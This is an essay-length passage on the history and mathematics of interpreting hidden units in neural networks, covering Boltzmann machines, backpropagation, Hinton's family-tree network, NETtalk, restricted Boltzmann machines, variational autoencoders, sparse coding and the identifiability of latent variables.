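The Boltzmann machine learned slowly because it had to reach equilibrium repeatedly, with and without the data, and its learning signal was a small difference between two noisy averages. Hinton nevertheless preferred it to backpropagation at first. In an interview with Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, he says he withdrew as an editor of the 1986 books on parallel networks because they were mainly about backpropagation, which he thought was a silly idea compared with the Boltzmann machine. He now calls that a mistake.

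### Training without a probability model

Backpropagation works on ordinary feedforward networks, in which the input determines every activation, so there is no equilibrium to wait for and no distribution over hidden states. It calculates how much a slight change in each weight would change the output error, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

Rumelhart and colleagues obtain these slopes by working backwards from the output with the chain rule of calculus. For sigmoid units and the squared error E defined earlier, the steps are:

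1. For an output unit with activation y and target d, the slope of the error with respect to the activation is y − d.
2. Multiplying this by y(1 − y), the steepness of the sigmoid at that point, gives the slope with respect to the unit's total input. Call this δ.
3. The slope for a weight coming into the unit is δ times the activation at the other end of the connection.
4. For a hidden unit, the slope with respect to its activation is the sum, over all the units it feeds, of their δ times the connecting weight. Steps 2 and 3 then apply to the hidden unit in turn, and so on down to the first layer.

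A small example network has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input is 1, the hidden activation is 0.5, the weight from hidden to output is 2, the output is 0.5 and the target is 1. The slope of the error with respect to the output is −0.5, so the output unit's δ is −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125. The slope with respect to the hidden activation is −0.125 × 2 = −0.25. A higher hidden activation would therefore reduce the error, so training raises it.

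If the outgoing weight were −2, with the output bias adjusted to keep the output at 0.5, the hidden unit's slope would be +0.25 and training would push its activation down instead, even though the example, target and error were unchanged. The direction in which a hidden unit's activation should move therefore depends on how the rest of the network is using it at that moment.

A network trained with backpropagation starts with random weights. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, explains that this is necessary because the procedure is deterministic, so two hidden units with the same connections and the same starting weights would receive the same corrections and remain identical. The Boltzmann machine could start with weights of zero because its units behaved randomly. In a backpropagation network, the initial weights supply the randomness, and they influence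 the role each hidden unit takes on.

One of the first hidden layers trained in this way was easy to interpret. Rumelhart and colleagues gave a network six inputs, each on or off, and trained it to report whether the pattern was symmetrical about its centre. The network had two hidden units and took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns to train. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern added up to zero and a negative bias kept the unit off. The sizes of the three pairs of weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern added up to zero. The second hidden unit had the same weights as the first, with every sign reversed.

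The output unit indicates symmetry when both hidden units are off. Each hidden unit turns on for 28 of the 56 asymmetrical patterns, and the other turns on for their mirror images. So one can describe exactly what each unit does, but it would be wrong to label either one alone an "asymmetry detector", because it misses half of the asymmetrical patterns.

### Reading the first hidden units

In the example that attracted the most attention, Hinton drew two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer", expressed with twelve relationship words such as "father" and "aunt". The network received the first person and the relationship, and had to turn on the output unit for every person who correctly completed the fact.

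Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that Colin was English or young, or that he resembled anyone else. The 24 person units fed a group of six hidden units, and the twelve relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a central layer of twelve, which fed a layer of six and then the 24 output units.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and examined the weights from people to the first six hidden units. Unit 1 mainly separated English from Italian people, a distinction that most of the other units ignored. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties appeared explicitly in the data.

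No unit in this group encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the second person, so the sex of the first adds nothing. One of the six relationship units encoded only the second person's sex. Hinton thought that a word like "spouse" would have created pressure to encode the first person's sex too. A hidden layer trained on these facts represents what is useful for completing them, which may leave out properties that people would mention first.

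Hinton held back four facts for testing and ran the procedure twice from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. The test was very small, but the right answers were hard to reach by simple association, because the first person in each test had never appeared with that answer during training. In every test case, the network also had a slight tendency to turn on the corresponding person in the other family, as one would expect if the two families shared most of the hidden code and differed mainly in unit 1.

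The labels came from looking at the weights, and Hinton made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every update. With this "weight decay", only weights that keep reducing the error stay large. He also noticed that weight decay sometimes spreads one function over two units, because two units with half-size weights have a smaller sum of squares than one unit with full-size weights.

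In his interview with Mitchell, Hinton remembers being able to interpret all six components. The 1986 papers name three of the six person units. Hinton also says that a *Nature* referee later told him this example had persuaded them to accept the backpropagation paper.

To avoid the question of whether the network really understands a word like "old", Hinton suggested that one could list the people for whom the unit with that label is active. Each unit then corresponds to a way of dividing the people into two sets, and a good hidden layer is one whose divisions make the regularities easy to express. A list is practical for 24 people, but it would be endless for a network that reads arbitrary text, so an interpreter has to use a word or phrase that goes beyond the cases examined.

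Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described a larger test, NETtalk, in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). The network took seven letters at a time as input and was trained to give the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, which stood for features of pronunciation and stress. After 50 passes through a text of 1,024 words, it got about 95% of the sounds right, and about 78% on further text from the same speaker.

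Eighty hidden units were too many to describe one by one, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked at patterns across the whole layer. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", they averaged the hidden activations over all its occurrences. They then grouped the 79 averaged patterns by similarity. The vowels separated completely from the consonants, and each had sensible subgroups. Networks that started from different random weights produced much the same groupings, although their individual units did not match.

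The two-state Markov model of English also separated vowels from consonants, but it was trained only on letters. The split in NETtalk is weaker evidence that the network discovered the distinction, because its training targets described how a speaker forms each sound and so already encoded vowels and consonants differently. The agreement between networks is more interesting, because it suggests that the relations between patterns in a hidden layer can be stable even when the roles of single units are not.

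In 1989, David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau wrote *What's Hidden in the Hidden Layers?* for *BYTE*, a general computing magazine. They found the contents of a hidden layer easy to identify in a geometrical problem, but thought that hidden layers were not yet fully understood. Pomerleau's work on ALVINN, a network that steered a van using camera images, showed how much the training examples could affect what hidden units represent. The units responded to whole roads in particular positions when all the training roads had the same width, but to single road edges when the width varied.

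These researchers all matched units or patterns to properties they could already name, but none of them changed a hidden activation to check whether the output would change as the label implied.

### Local and distributed representation

Researchers disagreed about whether a network should have units with simple labels. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit is part of many such patterns.

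The arguments for local representation were mostly about engineering. If one unit stands for "apple", a designer can add, remove or correct a fact about apples by changing a few connections. In a distributed representation, the same fact is spread over many weights that also store other facts. In the early 1980s it was also hard to see how a good set of patterns could arise. Ackley and colleagues offered the encoder as an answer to the question of how patterns arise, since it learns its codes without anyone choosing them.

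They also applied the encoder to a puzzle about how the part of the brain that sees a "wormy apple" could pass that information to the part that produces speech. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, who favoured local representation, had argued that the brain must either send coded messages over shared lines, which requires both ends to learn the code, or have a private line for every concept. The encoder uses shared lines and learns its codes at both ends together.

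Distributed codes are compact. Ten on-off units can form 1,024 patterns, but they can represent only ten concepts if each unit stands for one. Distributed codes can also tolerate errors. Ackley and colleagues trained an encoder with 40 examples and ten hidden units, which reached 98.6% accuracy. All its codes differed in at least two places, so one faulty unit could not turn one code into another. Hinton placed more emphasis on generalization. When similar concepts have similar patterns, what the network learns about one affects how it handles the others, as with the two families.

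Distributed codes can become ambiguous when a network has to represent several things at once. In the two-unit encoder, the codes (1,0) and (0,1) stand for different examples, but combining them gives (1,1), the code for a third. Local units would not have this problem. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, suggests using a separate group of units for each role in a structure, so that the patterns for different parts do not interfere with each other.

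He also argues in that paper that much of the dispute was confused, because "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between a network and a vocabulary. In the family-tree network, the representation of Colin is distributed, since several units represent him and each also helps represent other people. But unit 1 is local relative to the words "English" and "Italian". Any network would be local relative to a vocabulary with one word for each unit, and someone could always invent such a vocabulary.

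This seems right, and it makes it harder to ask whether a unit has a meaning. The "mixed" unit in the encoder would count as local if English had a word for "red square or blue circle", and it looks like a jumble only because English doesn't. We can more usefully ask whether people have, or could learn, a vocabulary that fits the units well enough to predict what the network will do.

### How far a function fixes its weights

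Swapping and flipping, which reduced 24 encoder solutions to three, apply to feedforward networks as well. In 1990 the engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen worked out the count for hidden units that use the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 with the property that tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output the same. So does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, together with its bias, because the two reversals cancel. A layer of M units therefore has

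M! × 2^M

equivalent settings. For two units this is 8, as in the encoder. For a layer the size of NETtalk's it is about 10¹⁴³. (The sigmoid has the same symmetry, except that flipping a unit also requires a change to the biases of the units it feeds.)

The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two networks, each with one hidden layer of tanh units, a single output and no superfluous units, give the same output for every input, they must have the same weights and biases, apart from the order and sign of their hidden units. A unit is superfluous if nothing depends on it, if its activation never varies, or if its activation always equals another unit's activation or the negative of it.

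Factor analysts were in a much worse position, because they could rotate their axes by any angle without changing the fit. In a tanh network, the nonlinearity ties the function to particular units. The next layer can undo a rotation of the hidden activations, but the rotated values are no longer tanh functions of weighted sums of the inputs, so they are not the activations of another network of the same kind.

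Sussmann's result is consistent with the two XOR networks of the first section, which have different hidden units but agree on the four inputs in the table. His condition is agreement on *every* input, and these networks disagree on others. For the input (2,0), network A outputs 0, since both its OR unit and its AND unit are on, while network B outputs 1. The networks use threshold units, but the same explanation holds for tanh units, since steep tanh curves can imitate thresholds as closely as one likes. No finite set of training examples can guarantee that two networks agree on every input.

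Fixing a network's weights also does not establish what its units represent. Sussmann's theorem applies whether or not the units match concepts people have words for. It also covers only networks that compute exactly the same function, not ones that are merely similar. Hinton's two family-tree runs gave different answers to at least one of the four test questions, so they computed different functions. Even a version of the theorem for deeper networks would therefore give no reason to expect a nationality unit in both.

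## Layered networks read as probabilistic models, 1990 to 2014

A probability model could give hidden units a meaning that their weights alone do not, as it did for the leaking pipe, provided that the activations are estimates of something in the model. Bengio, Courville and Vincent asked in *Representation Learning* whether hidden units are latent random variables or computational nodes, and the answer depends on whether the activations are such estimates.

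The best argument for latent variables is that they give a unit a role that a researcher can state. In a latent variable model, unlike an ordinary feedforward network, the unit is part of an account of how the data arose, so a researcher can switch it on and see what data the model generates. The model can learn without labels, and its posterior gives the uncertainty of each estimate. Hinton (2005) applied this view to the brain, arguing that if neurons are latent variables, the visual system is a probabilistic model with billions of them. Hinton conceded that existing algorithms would work poorly at that scale and described a series of better ones, the last of which trained a network with 1.7 million connections to generate handwritten digits.

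A posterior distribution over hundreds of hidden variables is usually impractical to calculate, and a classifier can't use it directly, so researchers reduce it to one number per unit, such as a mean or a most likely value. The argument for treating hidden units as computational nodes is that a network can learn to compute these numbers without calculating the posterior first. By 2012, experimental results supported this argument. A network trained only on labelled examples had cut the error on a standard 1,000-category image test from 26.1% to 15.3%, and researchers were finding that training a latent variable model first brought little or no improvement when labels were plentiful.

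### Restricted Boltzmann machines

In one kind of network, both answers are right. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a Boltzmann machine in which every connection joins a visible unit to a hidden one. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines*, trace the design to Paul Smolensky in 1986. Its energy is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼxᵢhⱼ − Σ aᵢxᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ

where the x's are visible states, the h's are hidden states, and a and c are biases. Once the data fix x, the energy is a constant minus a sum with one term per hidden unit:

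−E = constant + Σ hⱼtⱼ, with tⱼ = cⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢ

Probabilities are proportional to e^(−E), and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the posterior splits into one factor per hidden unit. That factor is e^(tⱼ) if the unit is on and 1 if it is off. Therefore

p(hⱼ=1|x) = e^(tⱼ)/(1 + e^(tⱼ)) = 1/(1 + e^(−tⱼ))

This is the sigmoid unit described in the first section. One pass through an ordinary sigmoid layer gives the exact posterior probability of every hidden unit.

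In a small example, two visible units are both on, and two hidden units each have a bias of −1. The first hidden unit has weights 2 and 1, so its total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The second has weights −1 and 3, so its total is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. Applying the sigmoid to these totals gives the probability that each hidden unit is on, 0.88 for the first and 0.73 for the second. The middle column of the table lists all four hidden patterns as a check on these probabilities.

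| Hidden units on | Relative probability | With a connection of −3 between the hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First only | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| Second only | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Both | 20.09 | 1.00 |

The middle column adds up to 31.19, and the patterns with the first unit on account for 27.48 of that, so the probability that the first unit is on is 0.88. If the two hidden units inhibit each other, as in the last column, the correct probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, but the sigmoids still give 0.88 and 0.73. Finding the exact probabilities then requires summing over all hidden patterns, and fifty units have about 10¹⁵ of them. Salakhutdinov and Hinton acknowledge that leaving out connections between hidden units removes many of the properties that made Boltzmann machines interesting.

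The match in the restricted machine is exact, but it is also easy to obtain. *Representation Learning* notes that an autoencoder with sigmoid units and shared weights uses the same two formulas, one in each direction, though it is usually trained differently. Any sigmoid layer with on-off inputs computes the exact posterior of some restricted Boltzmann machine, one with the same weights and hidden biases and any choice of visible biases. The first layer of an image classifier also defines such a machine, which might generate nothing like an image. An activation is therefore a useful estimate of a latent variable only if the model also fits the data.

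### Explaining away

*Connectionist learning of belief networks* (Neal, 1992) gave the connections a direction, building on a 1990 technical report, *Learning Stochastic Feedforward Networks*. In Neal's sigmoid belief network, the units come in a fixed order. Each unit switches on with a probability given by the same sigmoid rule as in a Boltzmann machine, but only earlier units affect it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole pattern of unit states, so learning does not need the Boltzmann machine's free-running phase.

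Suppose a blocked gutter can also make the surveyor's wall damp. A house has a leaking pipe with probability 0.1 and, independently, a blocked gutter with the same probability. The unit for dampness has a bias of −4 and a weight of 6 from each fault. The wall is damp with probability 0.02 if there is no fault, 0.88 if there is one, and almost 1 if there are both.

Generating an example takes one pass from the faults to the wall, but inferring the faults from the wall is harder. After the surveyor sees a damp wall, the probability of a leaking pipe is 0.49. If the gutter turns out to be blocked, this falls to 0.11, because the gutter already accounts for the damp. If the gutter is clear, the probability rises to 0.84. In this effect, called "explaining away", two independent causes become dependent once someone observes their common effect. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, by contrast, the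 hidden units are generally dependent until the data fix the visible units, which makes them independent.

Explaining away can even prevent a sigmoid unit from giving the right probability for a single cause. Suppose the surveyor also records whether the gutter overflows in rain, which happens with probability 0.9 if it is blocked and 0.1 if it is not. The exact probabilities of a leaking pipe are:

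| | No overflow | Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Dry wall | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Damp wall | 0.77 | 0.19 |

In log odds, an overflow lowers the estimate by 2.69 when the wall is damp and by only 0.11 when it is dry. A sigmoid unit adds the same weight for the overflow in both cases, so no choice of weights produces this table. A network with an extra hidden layer could produce it, since the table is a function of two on-off inputs. The units in that layer would be computational nodes that help compute the posterior but are not estimates of the pipe or the gutter.

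Neal estimated posteriors by Gibbs sampling, the same kind of repeated random updating that a Boltzmann machine uses. The method is general but slow, and it is hard to know how long to run it before the samples are reliable.

A single forward pass is enough when the known units come first in the order. In Neal's medical example, a network that runs from symptoms through hidden units to diseases can sample a diagnosis in one pass, although training it still needs the full procedure. A network that runs from diseases to symptoms is closer to how illness works, but it can't sample a diagnosis in one pass. Neal concluded that the arrows express probabilities and need not correspond to real influences.

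Neal cautioned that units that learn from data need not mean anything "in human terms". Earlier belief networks had come from experts, and each unit stood for a proposition the expert understood. Hinton and Srivastava describe the same difference in aims in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, saying that researchers who trained neural networks wanted the knowledge to come from the data and did not aim for interpretability.

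### A second network for the posterior

Another way to avoid slow sampling is to train a separate network to estimate the posterior. *Learning with hidden variables* (Roudi and Taylor, 2015) describes the Helmholtz machine as an early influential example. It has two sets of connections between its layers. The generative connections run downwards, from hidden causes to data, and are part of the probability model. The recognition connections run upwards and give a quick estimate of the hidden states.

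Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, alternated between training the generative connections and training the recognition connections. In the wake phase, real data enter at the bottom and the recognition connections produce hidden states. The generative connections then change to make each layer's states more likely given the layer above. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce artificial data, and the recognition connections learn to recover the hidden states that produced them.

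During the sleep phase, the hidden units have targets because the model generated the data from known hidden states. But these targets come from the model's current version of the causes, and early in training the generated data may look little like real data.

The recognition connections also treat the units in a layer as independent, given the layer below. For the damp wall, they can learn that each fault has a 49% probability, but independence then implies a 24% probability that both are present, when the correct figure is 5%.

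The variational bound measures the cost of such an approximation. Let q(z) be the estimated posterior and p(z|x) the true one. Then

ln p(x) = L + KL(q‖p)

L = average under q of [ln p(x,z) − ln q(z)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of ln q(z) − ln p(z|x). It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so L can never exceed ln p(x). This lower bound is a practical training target because calculating it does not require the true posterior.

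For the damp wall, ln p(x) is −1.70. The best q that treats the faults as independent has a divergence of 0.39 from the posterior, so the bound is −2.09.

Training can raise the bound by fitting the data better or by reducing the divergence. As Salakhutdinov and Hinton explain, it therefore tends to change the model until its true posterior resembles the approximation. This affects what the latent variables represent. A model with separate on-off variables for the pipe and the gutter loses 0.39 from the bound on every damp wall. A model with one four-valued variable ("neither", "pipe", "gutter" and "both") can give the data the same probabilities and lose nothing, so its bound is higher even though it fits the data no better.

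### Deep belief networks

In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, removed explaining away by using "complementary priors", which make the hidden causes dependent before the data are observed in just the way that cancels the dependence created by the data. In the damp wall example, the odds of a blocked gutter would have to be 43 times higher in houses with a leaking pipe than in other houses. The two faults would then be independent once the surveyor had looked at the wall, whether it was damp or dry.

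A restricted Boltzmann machine has such a prior built in, which is why its upward pass is exact. To build a deep network, researchers train one of these machines on the data, treat its hidden activations as data for a second machine, and continue upwards. Each new machine replaces the prior implied by the layer below. The new prior can fit the data better, but it no longer cancels the dependence exactly, so the upward pass becomes approximate. In the finished network, the top two layers have two-way connections and the rest have downward generative ones. Roudi and Taylor point out that, as in the Helmholtz machine, the upward connections are not part of the probability model.

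Salakhutdinov and Hinton also trained deep Boltzmann machines, which have two-way connections throughout. The estimate for a middle layer depends on the layers above and below it, so the network has to update its estimates repeatedly until they settle. Unlike a single upward pass, this computation contains loops.

Many researchers used these models only to find starting weights for a classifier, which they then trained by backpropagation. That training reduces the classification error and includes no term for the probability of the images. A hidden unit that estimated a latent variable before this training may be only a computational node afterward, even though it still applies the same sigmoid formula. This is because the training changes the weights without updating the generative half of the model to match.

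### Variational autoencoders

Masegosa, Cabañas and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Models with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that most probabilistic models allowed only linear relationships between variables until about 2010. They credit 2013 work by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling with helping to bring deep networks into such models. In Kingma and Welling's variational autoencoder, an encoder network estimates the posterior distribution of the latent variables, and a decoder network turns latent variables into a distribution over data.

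The model first draws each latent variable z from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder then calculates the distribution of x given z. In the other direction, the encoder takes x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable, which define the approximate posterior q(z|x). Training maximizes the variational bound in the form

L = average under q of ln p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

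The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes moving the posterior away from the prior, and for one latent variable the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An encoder output of μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.44. If the output is μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every x, the penalty is zero and the latent variable carries no information about the data.

Backpropagation cannot pass directly through a random draw, so the network calculates z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, which makes the gradients for μ and σ easy to compute. Frey had earlier studied a unit that adds Gaussian noise to its input before applying a sigmoid. Such a unit can behave like an ordinary deterministic unit, a random on-off unit, or something in between, so one network can mix all three.

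In a standard variational autoencoder the division is clear:

| Part of the network | What its numbers are |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers of the encoder | Steps in computing the posterior, fixed by x |
| Encoder outputs μ and σ | Parameters of the approximate posterior, fixed by x |
| z | A sample of the latent variables |
| Hidden layers of the decoder | Steps in computing the distribution of x, fixed by z |

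μ is an estimate, like the surveyor's 0.66, although people often call it "the latent". Someone who knows only x is uncertain about the values of the decoder's hidden units, just as with z, but z determines those units completely, so they add no randomness of their own. A network with millions of hidden units may have only a few dozen latent variables, and these may or may not match the causes that produced the data.

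### Sparse coding

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996 as a model of how the early visual cortex represents images. It describes each input x as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary W, with amounts h that minimize

‖x − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every nonzero entry of h, which pushes most entries to exactly zero. For a suitable noise level, the solution is also the most probable h in a latent variable model whose prior has a sharp peak at zero.

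Suppose the dictionary has two overlapping entries, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the input is (1, 0), and λ is 0.2. A simple layer that multiplies the input by each entry gives 1 and 0.8, so both units respond strongly. Sparse coding gives 0.9 and 0, because the first entry reconstructs the input so well that using the second would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. This competition between entries seems to help when labels are scarce. *Representation Learning* reports an experiment on small photographs in which sparse codes clearly beat other representations when there were fewer than 1,000 labelled examples per class.

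Under the probabilistic reading, an amount has no chance of being *exactly* zero, because the prior spreads probability smoothly over the values on either side of its peak. The method produces zeros only because it reports the most probable value instead of the average. *Representation Learning* also notes that the same formula is compatible with other probabilistic interpretations.

Finding h takes repeated steps. If the amounts can't be negative, a standard procedure for this example is

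new h = max(0, h + 0.5Wᵀ(x − Wh) − 0.05)

Each step compares the input with its reconstruction, adjusts the amounts and subtracts a small threshold. Starting from h = 0, the first step is an ordinary hidden layer. It calculates weighted sums of the input, adds a bias of −0.05 and replaces negative results with zero, which gives amounts of 0.45 and 0.35. In later steps, each unit also lowers the other's amount because their dictionary entries overlap, and the second amount reaches zero after about twenty steps.

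In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed writing a small number of these steps as the layers of a network and training the weights to bring the output as close as possible to the finished sparse code. The last layer then holds estimates of the latent amounts, and the earlier layers hold intermediate results. Someone who labeled an early unit from its responses might describe an overlap that later layers would remove.

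A related method, predictive sparse decomposition, trains a one-pass encoder together with the dictionary. It penalizes the difference between each sparse code and the encoder's output, which moves the codes toward values the encoder can compute. The encoder's limits therefore influence what the latent variables represent, as they do with the variational bound.

### Deriving a classifier from a latent variable model

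All these networks came with a probability model, but most classifiers do not, and researchers have tried to supply one afterwards. Lan and Barner (2019), in *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning*, treat each activation as the negative of an energy, so every hidden layer defines a probability distribution. But one can turn any list of numbers into a distribution by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Their interpretation therefore puts no restriction on the network, so it gives little help in deciding what a unit stands for.

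Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, made a more demanding attempt. They started with a model of how images arise and derived the operations of a convolutional network, a type of image classifier that applies the same small patterns of weights at every position. In the simplest version, a small image patch I is

I = a × (template for class c and nuisance g) + noise

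The nuisance g is anything irrelevant to the class, such as the object's position. The switch a is 1 if the template appears in the patch and 0 if it does not. To classify a patch, one looks for the most probable combination of c, g and a. Let s be the score for how well a template fits, which is a weighted sum of pixels plus a bias. The best choice of a then contributes

max(0 × s, 1 × s) = max(0, s)

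This is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most common hidden unit in such networks. Choosing the best position means taking the largest score among neighbouring positions, an operation called max pooling. For deeper networks, Patel and colleagues assume that an image forms in stages, from a coarse template to fine details, and show that each stage adds another layer of the same kind.

The derivation explains why these operations belong together, but it needs several assumptions. One is that noise is negligible, so that a single combination outweighs all the others. Suppose that class A fits at one position with a score of 3, and class B fits at two positions with scores of 2.8 each. Taking the maximum selects A, but adding up the probabilities selects B, because 2 × e^2.8 ≈ 32.9 is more than e^3 ≈ 20.1. An activation in this network is therefore the score of the single highest-scoring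 explanation, whereas a posterior would spread probability over the alternatives.

The deep version also assumes equally likely classes and nuisances, templates of equal overall strength, and no biases. It requires the intermediate templates to have no negative values, a condition that *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Deep Rendering Mixture Model* (2016) repeats. If they do have negative values, the correct step in each layer depends on signs from the layers above, so one upward pass is not enough.

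The last step in the argument matters most for interpretation. In the probability model, a template determines both the weights and the bias of its unit. Patel and colleagues drop this constraint because ordinary networks do not have it, and let training set all the weights and biases freely. The resulting network has the form of inference in their model, but its trained weights may not correspond to any templates. One could check this in a first layer. If the noise level and the prior for the switch are the same for all units, each bias should equal a constant minus a fixed multiple of the unit's summed squared weights. Biases that did not fit this relationship would be evidence against the model.

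Patel and colleagues tested a different prediction, that a network trained only to name objects would also learn about nuisances such as position, pose and lighting. They trained one on computer-generated images of cars, cats and other objects, and could recover information about all three nuisances from its layers. This is consistent with their model, but the pixels also contain that information, so a network could pass it along without estimating any latent variable.

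Their results are stronger for networks that they trained as probability models from the start. With all 60,000 labels on a standard set of handwritten digits, a five-layer version had an error rate of 0.89%, against 0.81% for a comparable convolutional network. With only 100 labels and the other images unlabelled, their best version had an error rate of 0.57%, against 22.98% for a published convolutional network. The convolutional network could not learn from the unlabelled images, so the comparison shows the value of modelling the data, but it is not evidence that the convolutional network had learned the same latent variables.

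## When data can fix the latent variables: theorems from 1999 to 2026

Training a network as a probability model does not guarantee that its latent variables are the ones that produced the data. Two models with different latent variables can give the data exactly the same probabilities, and then neither more data nor better training can show which is right. Statisticians call a model identifiable if this cannot happen. If p_θ(x) is the distribution of the data when the model's parameters are θ, the condition is that

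p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for every x implies θ = θ′

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the definition with a coin. Anyone who sees enough tosses can work out the probability of heads, so that model is identifiable. In a second model, a computer program draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. This model is not identifiable, because the chance of heads depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20.

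Few useful models meet the strict definition, so researchers prove theorems about what the data leave undetermined. If a model is identifiable *up to reordering and scaling*, each recovered variable is one of the true ones, perhaps in different units or with its sign reversed, and an interpreter can label the variables one at a time. Under some theorems, each variable may also be distorted separately, so that a unit might track the logarithm of size instead of size. If a model is identifiable only *up to a linear map*, each recovered variable may be a weighted sum of all the true ones. The layer as a whole then contains the right information, but a single unit may not correspond to anything simple. If a model is not identifiable even up to a linear map, the recovered variables can be an arbitrary nonlinear mixture of the true ones.

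### Why linear mixtures can be undone

Two microphones in a room with two speakers each record a different weighted sum of the voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. Its noiseless model is x = As, where s contains independent sources, x contains the same number of measurements, and A is an unknown invertible matrix. One can always rescale and combine the measurements so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1, which leaves only a rotation unknown. If the sources are Gaussian, the data cannot determine that rotation, which is the same problem the factor analysts had.

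Suppose instead that each source is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Rotating by 45 degrees gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is zero the other is not, so the rotation must be wrong. Each rotated variable is also closer to Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 2, compared with 1 for each source and 3 for a Gaussian. Sums of independent variables are generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can look for the weighted sums that are *least* Gaussian.

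For sources with smooth densities, the proof is short. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the two sources' densities, and suppose that rotating the sources by an angle t gives two variables that are again independent. The log density of independent variables is a function of one plus a function of the other, so differentiating it once with respect to each must give zero. For the rotated variables this means

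sin t cos t × [ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂

Either t is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs, or the bracket is always zero. Since s₁ and s₂ vary separately, the bracket is always zero only if both second derivatives equal the same constant, and only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative. Hyvärinen and colleagues give this argument for any number of sources, provided at most one is Gaussian. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved a more general version in the 1950s.

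### Why nonlinear mixtures cannot

Darmois also found, in 1952, the construction that defeats the nonlinear version. It works for any two measurements x₁ and x₂ and defines a new variable

g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight, then g is their weight percentile among people of the same height. Short and tall people are equally likely to be at the 90th percentile for their height, so this "relative weight" is independent of height. Height and relative weight together determine weight, so these two variables contain everything in the data. Someone could conclude that two independent latent variables, height and relative weight, had produced the measurements.

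But the same recipe works in the other order, giving weight and relative height. It also works after any smooth change of variables, such as starting from body mass index. Every version consists of independent variables that reproduce the data exactly. Requiring non-Gaussian variables does not narrow the choice, because a percentile can be stretched into any distribution. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalized the construction and showed that if nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions.

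Neural networks can approximate almost any mixing function, so this result applies to the decoder of a variational autoencoder.

### The hope for automatic separation

Many researchers nevertheless hoped that such autoencoders would separate the factors behind a set of images without supervision. For images of objects that vary in size, colour and position, one latent variable would represent size, another colour and another position. Researchers called this "disentanglement". They never agreed on a definition, but the main idea was that changing one factor should change only one number in the representation.

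The best-known attempt, the β-VAE of 2017, changes the training objective by one constant:

average under q of ln p(x|z) − β × KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary variational bound. A larger β increases the penalty on the information the latent variables carry, and pulls them toward a prior in which they are independent. Training was supposed to give each factor its own variable because that would incur the smallest penalty.

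Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the data cannot enforce disentanglement. Their theorem covers any prior that has a density and makes two or more latent variables independent. For every such prior, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. A decoder that first undoes f produces the same images from f(z) as the original decoder produces from z.

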